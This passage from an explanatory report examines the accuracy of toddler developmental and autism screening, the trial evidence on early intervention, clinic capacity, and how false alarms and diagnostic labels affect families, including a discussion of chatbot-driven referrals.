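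For the parent of a 20-month-old with only a handful of words, the closest study may be one from Toronto, *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* (Borkhoff, Imsirovic and colleagues, 2025). It tested a short questionnaire about speech and communication on 1,460 children at average risk. The questionnaire flagged 160 of them, and 15 of those (a PPV of 9.4%) had a long specialist consultation for a complex condition such as autism during an average follow-up of six and a half years. It missed another 23 children who had such a consultation. This outcome is strict, so a flagged child who only needed speech therapy would count as a false alarm. Neither parents nor doctors saw the results, so the flags could not have prompted the consultations. Flags could have done so in Philadelphia, which may have made the screen there look somewhat better than it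 was.

### Girls, children of color and poorer families

In Philadelphia, the PPV for girls was 7.7%, about half the overall figure. Guthrie and colleagues also found lower PPV and lower specificity for children of color and children from lower-income households.

These findings have different causes. In the Swedish study, the M-CHAT wrongly flagged 6.2% of non-autistic girls and 11% of non-autistic boys. Yet only 20% of the flagged girls were autistic, compared with 36% of the flagged boys, because clinicians had diagnosed autism in 2.9% of the girls and 8.8% of the boys. The same questionnaire result should therefore lead to a different probability of autism for a girl than for a boy, even if the questionnaire is no worse at judging girls.

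When specificity is lower in one group, the questionnaire wrongly flags a larger share of the children in that group who have no delay. In Sweden, the false-positive rate was 13.5% for children whose families spoke a non-Scandinavian language at home, about twice the 6.7% for other children, even though interpreters were available. In Toronto, about a quarter of the flagged children came from families with incomes under 40,000 Canadian dollars, compared with 7% of the unflagged children. About half of the flagged children had parents who had immigrated from non-industrialized countries, compared with 29% of the unflagged children.

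Some parents may have misread questions that researchers wrote with other families in mind. Some of the children may really have been behind in their development. Doctors may also have been slower to diagnose these children, so that a correct flag looked like a false one in the records. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's statement about the study cites earlier research in which Black and Hispanic children received their autism diagnoses years later than white children. The same delay may affect girls. Diagnoses in health records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

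The hospital also notes that the 9% of toddlers its clinics failed to screen came disproportionately from the groups more likely to get a false alarm: minority families, families who didn't speak English and families with lower incomes.

Even so, these children may be better off with screening than without it. Wallis, Davis Rivera and colleagues studied referrals to early intervention among children who failed a general developmental screen. White children were more likely to have a referral already, while Black children were more likely to get one at the visit where they failed the screen. They conclude that screening narrows the gap. A questionnaire that makes more mistakes with these children could still be fairer than leaving the decision to doctors, who seem to notice white children's delays sooner.

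### What a second stage does

Checking again before referring a child is an inexpensive way to remove wrong flags. On the M-CHAT-R/F, the revised version of the checklist, if a child has a moderate score of 3 to 7, a clinician goes back over the worrying answers with the parent in a follow-up interview. A child who scores 8 or more goes straight to assessment.

*Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports on 11,190 toddlers screened with a questionnaire in a district of Shanghai. The questionnaire flagged 459 of them. After local doctors held follow-up interviews, 105 flags remained, and specialists diagnosed autism in 33 of those children. The interviews raised the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged children who were diagnosed with autism, from 7% to 31%, and spared nearly 350 families a hospital assessment.

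The 31% may be too low. Of the 105 children, 22 never had the assessment, mostly because their parents didn't believe anything was wrong, and the researchers counted them as not autistic. Specialists assessed the other 83 and found that 40% were autistic. The study also followed children only to age three, so it would have missed any later diagnoses.

A second stage can't identify a child who passed the first. Twelve of the Shanghai toddlers who screened negative were diagnosed with autism by age three, after their doctors became concerned at later checkups. To catch more children at the first stage, the doctors also ran a brief test. They called the child's name twice, and if the child didn't look up, they asked for something simple, such as a wave goodbye. Fifteen children failed this test after passing the questionnaire, and three of them were autistic. The test may have caught these three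 because it didn't depend on the parent's account.

The interview also has to take place. In Shanghai, local doctors gave it immediately after the questionnaire, under supervision from a district hospital. The Philadelphia clinics used an electronic questionnaire but still did not carry out most of the interviews.

### A child just over the cutoff

The PPV is an average over all flagged children, from those just at the cutoff to those with the highest scores. In Scientific American's *How to Understand Your Child's Screenings for Autism and Other Conditions*, psychologist Chris Sheldrick illustrates this with an invented group of 690 children. Of these, 289 score at or above a questionnaire's cutoff of 6, and 157 of those 289 have a condition, so the PPV is 54%. But of the 73 children who score exactly 6, only 35 have a condition, or 48%. The PPV therefore overstates the chance of a condition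 for a child near the cutoff and understates it for a child with a very high score.

The difference is small in Sheldrick's example but was very large in Shanghai. Of the 46 toddlers there with high scores, 20 were autistic (43%). That leaves 13 autistic children among the 413 with moderate scores (3%). The questionnaire's overall PPV of 7% described neither group well, and nine in ten flagged children had moderate scores.

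*Is a Positive Developmental-Behavioral Screening Score Sufficient to Justify Referral?* (2017) uses this point to dispute the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice to refer children who screen positive. It argues that a positive result doesn't always justify referral, partly because the people who set the cutoffs have seldom weighed the benefits of referral against its drawbacks.

The obvious remedy is to report how likely the condition is given the child's own score. *Evidence-based use of scalable biomarkers to increase diagnostic efficiency* recommends a separate likelihood ratio for each range of scores. In Sheldrick's example, about 16% of children with a condition score exactly 6, as do about 8% of those without it, so that score roughly doubles the odds that a child has the condition. If the base rate is 2.8%, which Sheldrick gives as the current estimate for autism, a child who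 scores exactly 6 has slightly less than a 6% chance of having the condition. Clinicians or software can't make this calculation if the tool outputs only "positive" or "negative".

### How repeated checks add up

If a check wrongly flags 5% of unaffected children, about 23% of those who take five such checks will get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The chance of an unaffected child passing all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

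The ASQ works partly like this, because it scores communication, fine movement, gross movement, problem solving and personal-social skills separately. *Fruit and vegetable consumption before and during pregnancy and developmental delays*, a study of two-year-olds in Japan, counted a child as delayed if any of the five scores was more than two standard deviations below the average. If the areas were independent, 11% of children would score that low in at least one, and 29% would fall below the more usual cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations in at least one.

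Real checks can flag the same children, since a parent who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again next time. The total still grows with more checks, but more slowly than in the calculation. Suppose two questionnaires each flag a quarter of children, and half of those flagged by one are also flagged by the other, which is roughly the pattern in Massachusetts. Together, they flag 37.5% of children.

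False alarms also add up when parents ask a chatbot about their child every month, as some did in Erol and Erol's study. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, 46% of unaffected children would receive at least one within a year. The answers wouldn't be fully independent, so the real total would be lower, but a chatbot that rarely raises a false alarm in any single conversation could still alarm many families over time.

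Repeated checks also find more of the children who need help. Half of the Philadelphia toddlers took the M-CHAT/F twice, and the screen caught about half of the autistic children in that group, compared with 39% overall. Whether extra checks produce more or fewer wrong flags depends on how the clinic combines them. Wrong flags accumulate if failing any one check is enough for a referral. Requiring a child to fail a second check after the first, as with the M-CHAT interview, removes most of the wrong flags but also some correct ones.

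### Whether a false positive is really false

The main reply to these figures is that many "false positives" are children who could use some help anyway. Psychologist Frances Glascoe made this case in 2001 with a US sample of 512 children aged seven months to eight years. Each child took at least two screening tests and a full set of diagnostic tests. Glascoe compared children without a disability who had failed screening with those who had passed.

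Of the false positives, 70% scored below the 25th percentile on at least one diagnostic measure, compared with 29% of the children who had passed. The false positives averaged 9 to 14 points lower in language, intelligence, academic achievement and everyday skills. They were also more likely to be nonwhite and to have parents who hadn't finished high school, but the difference in scores remained after Glascoe adjusted for family background. Glascoe concluded that testing these children may be worth the money, because it can direct them to preschool programs, tutoring or speech therapy even if they don't qualify for special education.

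The comparison with children who passed is good evidence that wrong flags aren't random. But the 25th percentile is a loose cutoff for a low score. A quarter of children score below it on any given test, whereas the usual cutoff for delay, 1.5 standard deviations below average, is near the 7th percentile. Screening and diagnostic tests also measure similar skills, so children who narrowly fail one will probably do worse than average on the other. And 30% of the false positives had no low score.

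Glascoe's false-positive group was also unusually large. Judging by the percentages, it included about half of the children without a disability, although Glascoe puts the usual rate for screening tests at 15% to 30%. Perhaps children were included if they failed any one of several tests. If so, they may differ from children flagged by a single questionnaire.

Later studies give mixed support. Schenkman reports that 72% of the flagged children in Philadelphia had a developmental problem. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite another study, in which 18% of children who failed autism screens later received an autism diagnosis and 59% received a different neurodevelopmental diagnosis. But in Sweden, 115 of the 180 flagged children who weren't autistic, or 64%, had received no developmental diagnosis by the end of follow-up. These children had serious medical problems at birth and lived in a country with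 free and frequent checkups, so doctors had many chances to find a developmental problem. Some were only three when the study ended, however, and may have received a diagnosis later.

In Toronto, where nobody acted on the flags, 22% of the flagged children later had an extended or specialized pediatric consultation, compared with 10% of the rest. As a group, the flagged children needed more attention, but 78% of them had no such consultation during the follow-up.

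Glascoe's argument works much better for flags that recommend a closer look than for flags that name a condition. In Philadelphia, 72% of the flagged toddlers had a developmental problem, but only 15% were autistic. A chatbot that brings up autism because a toddler says few words is naming a condition, and the suggestion wouldn't be correct just because the child does need speech therapy.

Glascoe's study also doesn't show that the wrongly flagged children benefited from a referral. It measured their test scores but didn't follow them to see whether they received help or whether it made a difference.

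## Whether being found early helps the child

A flag helps a child only if a doctor refers the child, a specialist does an assessment, and the family receives a service that works. The service must also help the child more than the same service would a little later, because parents or doctors would have noticed many of these children anyway. The evidence is good for the early steps and much weaker for the last one.

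### Trials of screening

Guevara, Gerdes and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of Developmental Screening in an Urban Setting*, randomly assigned 2,103 children under 30 months to three groups. Most were African American and came from families with incomes below $30,000. In two groups, parents filled in the ASQ and the M-CHAT, one group with help from office staff and the other without. In the third, doctors checked milestones at each visit.

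| | Screening with staff help | Screening without staff help | Milestone checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified with a delay | 23.0% | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Referred to early intervention | 19.9% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
| Eligible for early intervention | 7.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Screening roughly doubled the share of children who qualified for help, and they reached an evaluation sooner. The additional referrals seem to have been about as good as the usual ones, since around three in ten referred children in every group were eligible. This is some evidence against the Canadian panel's worry that screening fills clinics with children who don't need them. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Developmental screening phone increases referrals* describes a second US trial, in which screening children by phone also raised referrals.

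Neither result shows that the children did better. Guevara and colleagues' trial was also far too small to detect an improvement. Screening with staff help made 4 more children in every 100 eligible for services. Even if all 4 received a therapy that raised their scores by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, the whole group's average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, because the other 96 children's treatment didn't change. A trial would need about 15,000 children in each group to reliably detect a difference that small.

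The Dutch trial followed children for longer, to age eight. In *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Screening for Language Delay in Toddlers*, van Agt, van der Stege and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 55 child health doctors, who had 11,440 children in their care, to their usual monitoring or to a five-minute language interview with parents, once at 15 or 18 months and again at 24 months. At age eight, children in the two groups were about equally likely to have repeated a grade (relative risk 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.21) and to have very low reading scores.

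Fewer children in the screening group attended a special school (2.7% against 3.7%). The relative risk was 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.02, so the true effect could be anything from a halving to no reduction. Van Agt and colleagues treated this as a success and suggested nationwide screening. They had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for benefit and makes it easier for a result in the hoped-for direction to count as significant. By the usual two-sided test, none of the seven main outcomes differed significantly. Two of the five researchers also worked for the foundation that created the screening interview.

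The Canadian panel cited the same trial as evidence that screening made no difference at school. That slightly overstates the case against screening. A third of the children in the screening group never had the interview, for reasons such as holidays, and the researchers could trace the schooling of only 57% of the children whose parents they contacted. Screening also changed treatment very little. According to parents, 10.8% of the screening group and 8.6% of the control group had received help with language before age five. For those extra 2 in 100 children to explain the whole fall in special schooling, the help must have kept almost half of them out of a special school. Speech therapy is unlikely to be that effective, although screening may also have led to earlier treatment for some children who would have been treated anyway.

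Children who completed both interviews did better than children who had neither, and significantly fewer of them were in special schools. But parents who keep every appointment probably differ from those who don't, and this comparison is no longer randomized.

The evidence review behind the 2024 US statement, *Screening for Speech and Language Delay and Disorders in Children*, found no eligible study that compared screening with no screening. The Dutch trial apparently didn't meet the review's criteria. That disputed trial from the 1990s is therefore the only direct evidence on whether screening toddlers' language helps them at school.

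### Trials of treatment

Without better screening trials, supporters have to argue first that screening finds children with delays, and then that treatment helps such children. Some evidence supports the second claim. The Canadian panel's reviewers pooled three small trials of language therapy, with a total of 239 children aged two to five, and found an average gain of 0.81 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15, that is 12 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.60, or from almost nothing to 24 points.

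Two earlier reviews of intensive autism programs, which provide 20 to 40 hours of individual teaching a week, found gains in cognitive scores of 1.34 and 0.76 standard deviations. The reviewers seriously doubted these figures because the trials were small, people who knew which children had received treatment could influence the results, and researchers may not have published trials with disappointing outcomes. All three problems tend to make a treatment look better than it is.

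The 2024 review covers 17 treatment trials with 1,517 children. Its most useful finding for the parent of a 20-month-old is that two 11-session courses teaching parents how to encourage a child to talk improved children's spoken language, while a six-session course made no difference. In another trial, toddlers who worked individually with a speech-language pathologist for 12 weeks improved on several measures of spoken language. Results were weaker for skills less closely related to the therapy. Only one of the four trials that measured early literacy found a benefit.

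None of the 17 trials enrolled children whom doctors had found through routine screening. Parents, teachers or clinicians had usually noticed a problem first, or the family had answered an advertisement. Children found only by screening probably have milder delays, and Van Agt and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 60% of language delays at age two to three resolve on their own. A therapist who treats 100 such toddlers and finds 70 of them talking normally a year later may feel very successful, but 60 might have done so without treatment.

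Recovery also means fewer flagged children could benefit from being found early. In the example from the previous section, 29 of every 100 children flagged by the ASQ had a delay. If 60% of those delays resolved without help, only about 12 of the 100 would have a lasting one.

The benefit also depends on parents, and one who has worried for months is more likely to attend 11 sessions and practice at home than one who learned of the problem from a form. But a child with a mild delay may need less help, so a light program could in principle be enough. Researchers in Melbourne tested a light program for parents of toddlers whom a survey at routine checkups had identified as slow to talk, and found little evidence that it improved the children's language.

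### Starting earlier with autism

Some autism trials test timing more directly. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe one in which toddlers on the autism spectrum began the same parent-led program at either 18 or 27 months. Those who started at 18 months made greater gains in language, social communication and daily living skills. This is much better evidence for acting early than the usual comparison between families who happened to find help at different ages. But it doesn't show whether the late starters catch up by school age.

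In *Effect of Preemptive Intervention on Developmental Outcomes*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) studied 103 Australian infants aged 9 to 14 months who showed early behavioral signs of autism. Half the families received a five-month program at home that used video. *Autism as emergent and transactional*, an essay by one of the therapy's developers, explains that the program helps parents notice and respond to what their baby is communicating, rather than trying to remove unwanted behavior.

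At age three, 7% of the children in the program met the criteria for autism, compared with 21% of those who received the usual care. At these rates, one fewer child would meet the criteria for every seven families who took part. But the researchers reassessed only 89 children at that age, so the percentages represent about three children in the program and nine in usual care. Two or three different diagnoses would have changed the result considerably.

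An earlier trial of the same therapy was less encouraging, though it was even smaller. *Parent-mediated intervention versus no intervention for infants at high risk of autism* involved 54 families whose history gave their babies a higher chance of autism. The babies' attention to their parents improved by 0.29 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.26 to 0.86, which includes a slight worsening.

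Whitehouse and colleagues' result may not apply to screening either, because someone was already concerned about the infants in their study. According to *Parent-mediated early intervention in infants and toddlers at elevated likelihood for autism*, a 2026 review by Kurmashev and Karaieva, the infants came from a government service for children with developmental delays, and a health professional or the family had referred them there. The review also cites a pooled analysis which found that very early programs do not produce consistently large gains by age three, and a 2024 evidence update that was still inconclusive about children found by screening.

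Children can get help without being flagged first. The 2024 review includes two trials of language programs for whole preschool classes, and both found some improvement. *Oral language enrichment in preschool improves children's language skills* (West, Lervåg and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from another preschool program. A program for the whole class avoids false alarms because nobody has to decide at 20 months which children will need it, but it can't replace individual therapy for a child with severe difficulties.

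### Where children drop out after a flag

Many flagged children never reach treatment. In a hospital network with an unusually high screening rate, doctors made no specialist referral for 344 of the 530 children the M-CHAT flagged, according to The Transmitter's *Positive screen for autism often does not spur further evaluation*. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that in another large network, 40% of children who screened positive received at least one of the recommended referrals and under 4% received all of them.

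Some of these decisions may have been right. Most children the M-CHAT flags are not autistic, and a doctor who knows the child may have good reason to wait. But most of the children who failed a screen in the first network later received a neurodevelopmental diagnosis, so doctors must have failed to refer many children who needed an assessment.

Children who are referred then wait for a diagnosis. In one large set of US records, an average of 27 months passed between a child's first developmental screen and an autism diagnosis. In a British study, families waited an average of 375 days for a diagnosis. Screening may still have led to earlier diagnoses for the children it flagged. In a US cohort that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, children who screened positive were diagnosed with autism at an average age of 38.5 months, compared with 48.5 months for those who did not screen positive. But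 the children who screened positive probably had more obvious signs, which would have led to an earlier diagnosis even without screening.

Nationally, the gain is hard to see. *Pediatric Autism Identification in Primary Care From 2013 to 2023* (2026) found that the average age of US children when their families first heard about the autism stayed at 5.3 years throughout the decade. Wall (2026), in *Medicaid kids with autism are diagnosed at 5*, an opinion piece written with Esther Wojcicki, puts the further wait for help at 201 days for children on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. (Wall founded Cognoa, the maker of Canvas Dx, and so has an interest in faster diagnosis.)

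Practical support can reduce these losses. *Family Navigation to Reduce Disparities in Early Intervention Services* reports a 2026 trial by Guevara, Gerdes and colleagues involving 358 children who had been referred, most often for speech, and were 20 months old on average. The researchers assigned some families a navigator, someone with experience of early intervention who explained the system and helped with obstacles. With a navigator, 64.4% of children started services, compared with 54.7% without one.

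After 12 months, the children's cognitive and language scores did not differ between the two groups. The trial can't show that the services don't work, because the navigator led only about 10 more children in every 100 to receive them. If services raised each of those children's scores by 10 points, the group average would rise by only one point, too little for a trial of this size to detect. PolicyLab's *Family Navigation to Reduce Disparities in Early Intervention Services* (2026), a summary from the hospital institute behind the trial, reports that only 73% of the children completed the final assessment and that the researchers had no scores from before the services began.

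### More flags, same number of specialists

An AI tool that reaches millions of parents could quickly increase the number of children flagged, while training specialists takes years. Whitney Guthrie, who led the Philadelphia screening study, says in The Transmitter's *Average autism diagnosis delayed by more than two years* that the need for autism evaluations "greatly eclipses our country's capacity". In Britain, referrals rose by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while three-quarters of assessment services reported that their funding had stayed the same or fallen.

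Suppose a clinic can assess 100 children a month and receives 100 referrals, 40 of them for children who have the condition. Then parents start using a chatbot that leads to 200 more referrals a month, of which 15% are correct, as in Philadelphia. The clinic accepts children regardless of how likely they are to have the condition.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred | 100 | 300 |
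| Referred children with the condition | 40 | 70 |
| Children assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Assessed children with the condition | 40 | 23 |

The chatbot has found 30 more children with the condition, yet the clinic now diagnoses 17 fewer. The waiting list grows by 200 children a month, so after a year the clinic would need two years to assess everyone on it. This illustrates the Canadian panel's objection that wrong flags take assessments away from children with evident difficulties. Assessing the additional referrals would also be expensive. The British study found that each child's diagnosis took 11.5 hours of professional time. At that rate, 200 more children a month would take 2,300 hours, or the full working time of about 15 people.

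The clinic could protect the original group by seeing those children first. It would then diagnose 40 a month as before, but the additional flags would achieve nothing, because the clinic would never reach the newly flagged children. More flags help only if the clinic can tell which of these children need an assessment more urgently than some in the original group. This is easier with a tool that shows a probability and the observations behind it than with one that shows every parent the message "seek an evaluation".

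Chatbot use could also make the queue less fair. In the Turkish survey of families in pediatric rehabilitation, the most educated parents were far more likely to use ChatGPT. If the same is true of parents asking about a possible delay, new referrals will come disproportionately from families who are already good at getting appointments, and children whose parents never asked a chatbot will wait longer.

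The capacity to diagnose autism can grow. Illinois now allows more kinds of professionals to diagnose it, as Lewis (2026) reports in *How a Northwestern study changed who can diagnose autism in Illinois*. Trained primary care doctors can also settle some cases, partly with the help that devices such as Canvas Dx are meant to provide. An AI system used this way shortens the queue, while a chatbot that only raises concerns lengthens it. But new capacity can disappear. The University of Rochester cut waits by using federal pandemic money to bring autism evaluations into the city's schools, but the money ran out, according to Stephen (2026) in *Children can wait months for autism screening*.

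Whether early flagging helps also depends largely on where the family is referred. The 20-month-old who says only a few words can get a hearing test and an early intervention evaluation without waiting to see an autism specialist.

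## What false alarms and diagnostic labels do to families

A flag can harm a family in two ways. If it is wrong, the parents worry until someone withdraws it, and perhaps for some time afterwards. If it leads to a diagnosis, the child may carry a label for years, whether or not the label is right. Most studies cover only one of these harms, and a finding that worry fades after an all-clear is weak evidence about families who never get one.

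### Parents after a developmental screen

Until recently, almost nobody had measured how parents feel after a developmental check. Two 2021 reviews, *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* and *Screening for language and speech delay in children under five years*, found no studies of the harms of either kind of screening. The USPSTF had no data from parents when it judged the harms of autism screening to be small, and based its judgment on the accuracy of the tests and the mildness of the treatments.

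Eilenberg, Kizildag and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Universal Autism Screening*, interviewed 26 caregivers whose children had screened positive for autism but turned out not to have it. The caregivers described anxiety while waiting for the assessment. They also said that they had learned about child development, that their children had received useful services, and that they would all go through it again. This is encouraging, but these families had finished the process and benefited from it. A family still on a waiting list might answer differently.

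The first large survey, *Psychological Impact of Autism Screening on Caregivers* (Aishworiya, Gangi and colleagues, April 2026), covered 1,272 caregivers who had filled in online autism questionnaires when their children were between 6 and 24 months old. About 35% recalled at least one negative feeling, most often worry. Of these, more than half said it had lasted less than a day, and 86% called it mild or barely noticeable. Only 32 caregivers, or 2.5% of the sample, had felt bad for a month or more.

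Among parents of children who turned out to be autistic, 71% reported negative feelings. The share was 28% among parents whose children never had an assessment, and nearly all of those children had screened negative. Among parents whose children were assessed by clinicians and found not to be autistic, it was 37%. This is the best available figure for false alarms, since 94% of those children had screened positive. First-time parents were also more likely to report negative feelings than parents with older children (43% against 28%).

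Aishworiya and colleagues overstate how strongly their results support screening every child. Parents were asked how they felt while filling in the questionnaires, before they knew the result, and most were answering at least a year later. The email that told parents about a positive screen also said that many assessments find nothing wrong, and it offered a free assessment by video. Parents in an ordinary clinic may get neither the reassurance nor the assessment. Although 86% of caregivers reported a positive feeling, the most common one was "curious", which does little to offset a month of worry.

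An older trial did compare parents in randomly assigned groups. Cadman, Chambers and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluation of public health preschool child development screening*, studied 4,797 children aged four to five who were registering for kindergarten in Ontario. One group took a general developmental test, and those who failed got a follow-up program: a referral to their doctor, a meeting between teacher and school nurse, counseling for the parents and monitoring at school. A second group took the test, but children who failed got no follow-up. A third group took no test.

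Three school years later, the children who had failed the test and received the program did no better in achievement, cognition or behavior than those who had failed it and received nothing. But the parents of children in the program worried more about how their children were doing at school, which Cadman and colleagues called a potentially harmful effect of labeling. Many of these parents had reason to worry, because children who failed the test went on to have far more school problems than other children. However, parents in the comparison group worried less even though their children had failed the same test, so the program itself seems to have added to the worry.

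### What newborn blood tests show about false alarms

Research on false alarms is much more advanced for newborn screening, in which a laboratory tests a few drops of a baby's blood for rare diseases, than for developmental screening. As in routine developmental screening, parents usually have no reason to expect bad news, and many flags are wrong.

For *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China*, Tu, He and colleagues (2012) interviewed parents in Beijing more than six months after further tests had cleared their babies of a metabolic disorder. On a standard questionnaire about parenting stress, 17% of these mothers scored in the clinical range, where treatment may be necessary, compared with none of the mothers whose babies had passed the first test. Of the mothers who had a false alarm, 39% worried about their child's future development, compared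 with 10% of the others, and 21% said their child needed extra care, compared with 5%. Fathers in the two groups did not differ in these worries.

These differences are large, but the study was small, and the 17% represents 8 of 47 mothers. Fewer than half of the families contacted took part, and those with a false alarm were poorer and less educated than the others and had older babies (12 months on average, against 7). Their children had also been hospitalized three times as often in their first six months. Anxious parents may seek more care, but a sick baby is also more likely to have both an abnormal blood result and a hospital stay.

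A larger study in southern China suggests that most of the stress passes. *Effects of a false-positive result in newborn congenital hypothyroidism screening on parents* (Tu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 parents who had received a false alarm with 1,040 who had not. Congenital hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid from birth, can cause intellectual disability if untreated. When the babies were about six weeks old, mothers in the false-alarm group averaged 74 on the stress questionnaire, compared with 62 for the other mothers. A year later, the false-alarm group's mothers averaged 63, and only their scores for difficulties in the relationship with the child were still slightly raised.

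By then 43% of the parents in the false-alarm group had dropped out, and the researchers had measured the comparison group only once. Stress might have fallen in both groups as the babies got older, in which case some of the gap between the groups would remain.

Chudleigh and Holder (2024), in *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results*, reviewed 24 papers and found that they disagree on almost every outcome:

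| | Reassuring findings | Worrying findings |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Back to the national average after 3 months (France); same as other parents at 2 months and at a year (Canada) | More negative emotions at 4 months (Netherlands); more stress in mothers at 6 months (two US studies) |
| Seeing the child as fragile | Low or no different from other parents (France, Canada, Netherlands) | 36% concerned about their baby's health (one study of metabolic disorders); some parents constantly watching for symptoms (US) |
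| Use of health care | No difference at 6 months (US) | More doctor visits or hospital stays (several studies in Canada, the US and China) |

Some parents even said that the scare had brought them closer together or helped them see what mattered.

Several of the reassuring results concern cystic fibrosis, a lung and digestive disease that doctors can usually rule out with a sweat test. In one US study, 94% of parents understood after a negative sweat test that their child did not have the disease. That may be why they recovered quickly, although the studies also differ in country, decade and questionnaire. *Outcomes of Universal Newborn Screening Programs* describes a similar result from a study of hearing tests in Utah. Mothers whose babies failed the first test were slightly more worried than other mothers, but the difference was gone within six weeks. Only half of the mothers answered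 the second survey.

A recent English study shows how a quick answer helps. In *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening*, Holder, Musa and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 parents whose babies had tested positive for severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited immune disorder that can kill in the first year of life. The test has a specificity of 99.94%, but the disease is so rare that about 98 of every 100 positive results are false. A specialist phoned the parents, usually saw the baby the next day and usually had the answer on the day of the visit.

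The night in between was terrible for some families. One mother said she and her husband "took it in turns to have panic attacks". Most parents searched online against the hospital's advice, and often came away more frightened. Afterwards, parents saw their child as vulnerable until the baby got over an ordinary cold, which they took as proof that the immune system worked. On questionnaires, they rated their own general health below the population norm, but their anxiety scores did not differ significantly from it.

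### Vulnerable child syndrome

In 1964 the physicians Morris Green and Albert Solnit described children who had recovered from a serious illness but whose parents still expected them to die young. The parents found it hard to leave their children with anyone else or to set limits. The children had trouble separating from their parents, worried about their bodies and did badly at school. Green and Solnit called this the vulnerable child syndrome.

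Later researchers applied the idea to milder scares, including false alarms. Tu and colleagues, in their Beijing study, summarize the syndrome as having three parts: a condition or a "non-disease" such as a false-positive result, parents who misunderstand what it means, and lasting, unjustified anxiety about what could happen to the child.

A false alarm about development could start the same process, and the worry may well last longer than it does after a blood test. A blood or sweat test can often settle the matter, but a developmental assessment at 20 months can establish only that a child doesn't meet the criteria for autism now. The child may meet them later. *The stability of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule‐2 in children* followed younger siblings of autistic children, who have a raised chance of autism themselves. Of the 61 who scored below the cutoff on a standard autism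 observation at 14 months, 28 scored above it at 36 months, so a clinician who tells the parents of such a child to stop worrying would often be wrong.

British families seeking an autism diagnosis have also waited far longer than the English parents did, about a year on average rather than a day. Daily life also gives them less evidence that their child is well. A baby who gets over a cold probably has a working immune system, but a toddler who has a tantrum or ignores a visitor could be showing a sign of autism or behaving like any other two-year-old, so parents who have learned to look for signs will keep finding them.

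Other differences make the comparison look too pessimistic. A possible speech delay is less frightening than a disease that could kill a newborn. Many parents already had concerns, so the flag is less of a shock, and some are glad someone has taken them seriously. The anxiety is also easier to justify, because many children wrongly flagged for autism have another developmental problem. Parents who respond by talking and reading more with a late talker aren't treating the child as fragile in the way Green and Solnit meant.

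The newborn percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for developmental flags. After a developmental flag, parents' first shock is probably smaller and their worry probably lasts longer, but both are guesses until researchers follow parents from the day of the flag.

Parents are more likely to go without an all-clear when the alarm comes from a chatbot. The English hospitals that raised an alarm also had to resolve it. But if a chatbot mentions autism and the parent never books an appointment, nobody will withdraw the suggestion, however carefully the chatbot worded it.

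### What a lasting label does

*Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of people without symptoms who were screened and either did or did not receive a label. Five of the studies had enough anxiety data to pool. On a scale from 20 to 80, the change in anxiety right after the result was 7 points worse for labeled people than for the rest. On average, labeled people moved from the normal into the clinical range, then returned to normal within three months.

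The drop in anxiety that Sims and colleagues reported may not mean that people get used to a label. They counted a "likely" condition as a label, so some of the labels were flags, and only three studies measured anxiety again later. One tested pregnant women for a bacterium that can infect the baby during birth and questioned them again a week after the birth, when most of the danger was over. Another screened for fetal abnormalities, and 26 of its 30 positive results were false. The women in these studies may have calmed down because the threat had gone.

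In the third study, the label was not withdrawn. Women who learned that they had low bone density were still more anxious three months later than before the test, while those with good results were slightly less anxious. But a separate study of people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, also a lasting diagnosis, found no difference in general well-being after six or twelve months.

The review provides little evidence about young children. All 16 studies concerned physical conditions. Six examined parents' reactions to tests during pregnancy. Only one included labeled children, and it counted days off school among 10- to 18-year-olds with high blood pressure. The review also left out studies of people labeled with intellectual disabilities. Unlike a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a diagnosis of autism might change how other people interpret everything a person does.

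Most evidence on developmental labels comes from interviews and from comparisons that are hard to interpret. The most concrete benefit of a label is access to help. In *Anticipation of a therapeutic odyssey following predictive testing*, researchers asked parents what they would do if a test predicted that their infant would develop autism. All of them intended to find services, and those already familiar with autism also planned to seek insurance and disability payments. But most services and benefits require a formal diagnosis, so a prediction alone could cause these parents the fear that comes with a label without getting them help.

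Finding out early may also be easier on parents than finding out late. *Parental Depression and Anxiety Associated with Newborn Bloodspot Screening* reports that parents who learned of a rare disorder through newborn screening had lower odds of depression than those who learned of it through symptoms or family history. This could be partly because children diagnosed from their symptoms were already ill. Still, it is hard on a family to spend months knowing that something is wrong without knowing what, and a diagnosis ends that uncertainty.

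The reported harms are just as varied. Aishworiya and colleagues cite interviews with 83 parents, pediatricians and early intervention staff, who described parents withdrawing from friends, strain between parent and child, and grief at no longer seeing the child as "typically developing". Batstra and Thoutenhoofd mention stigma, lost confidence and lower expectations from teachers, and say that diagnosis doesn't improve most children's quality of life in the long run.

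That last claim is as difficult to test as their claim about psychiatric treatment, because children with a diagnosis usually had greater difficulties to begin with. A fair comparison needs children with the same difficulties, only some of whom have the label, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign diagnoses at random. The claims of benefit have the same problem, because families who describe relief don't know how they would have felt with good support and no diagnosis.

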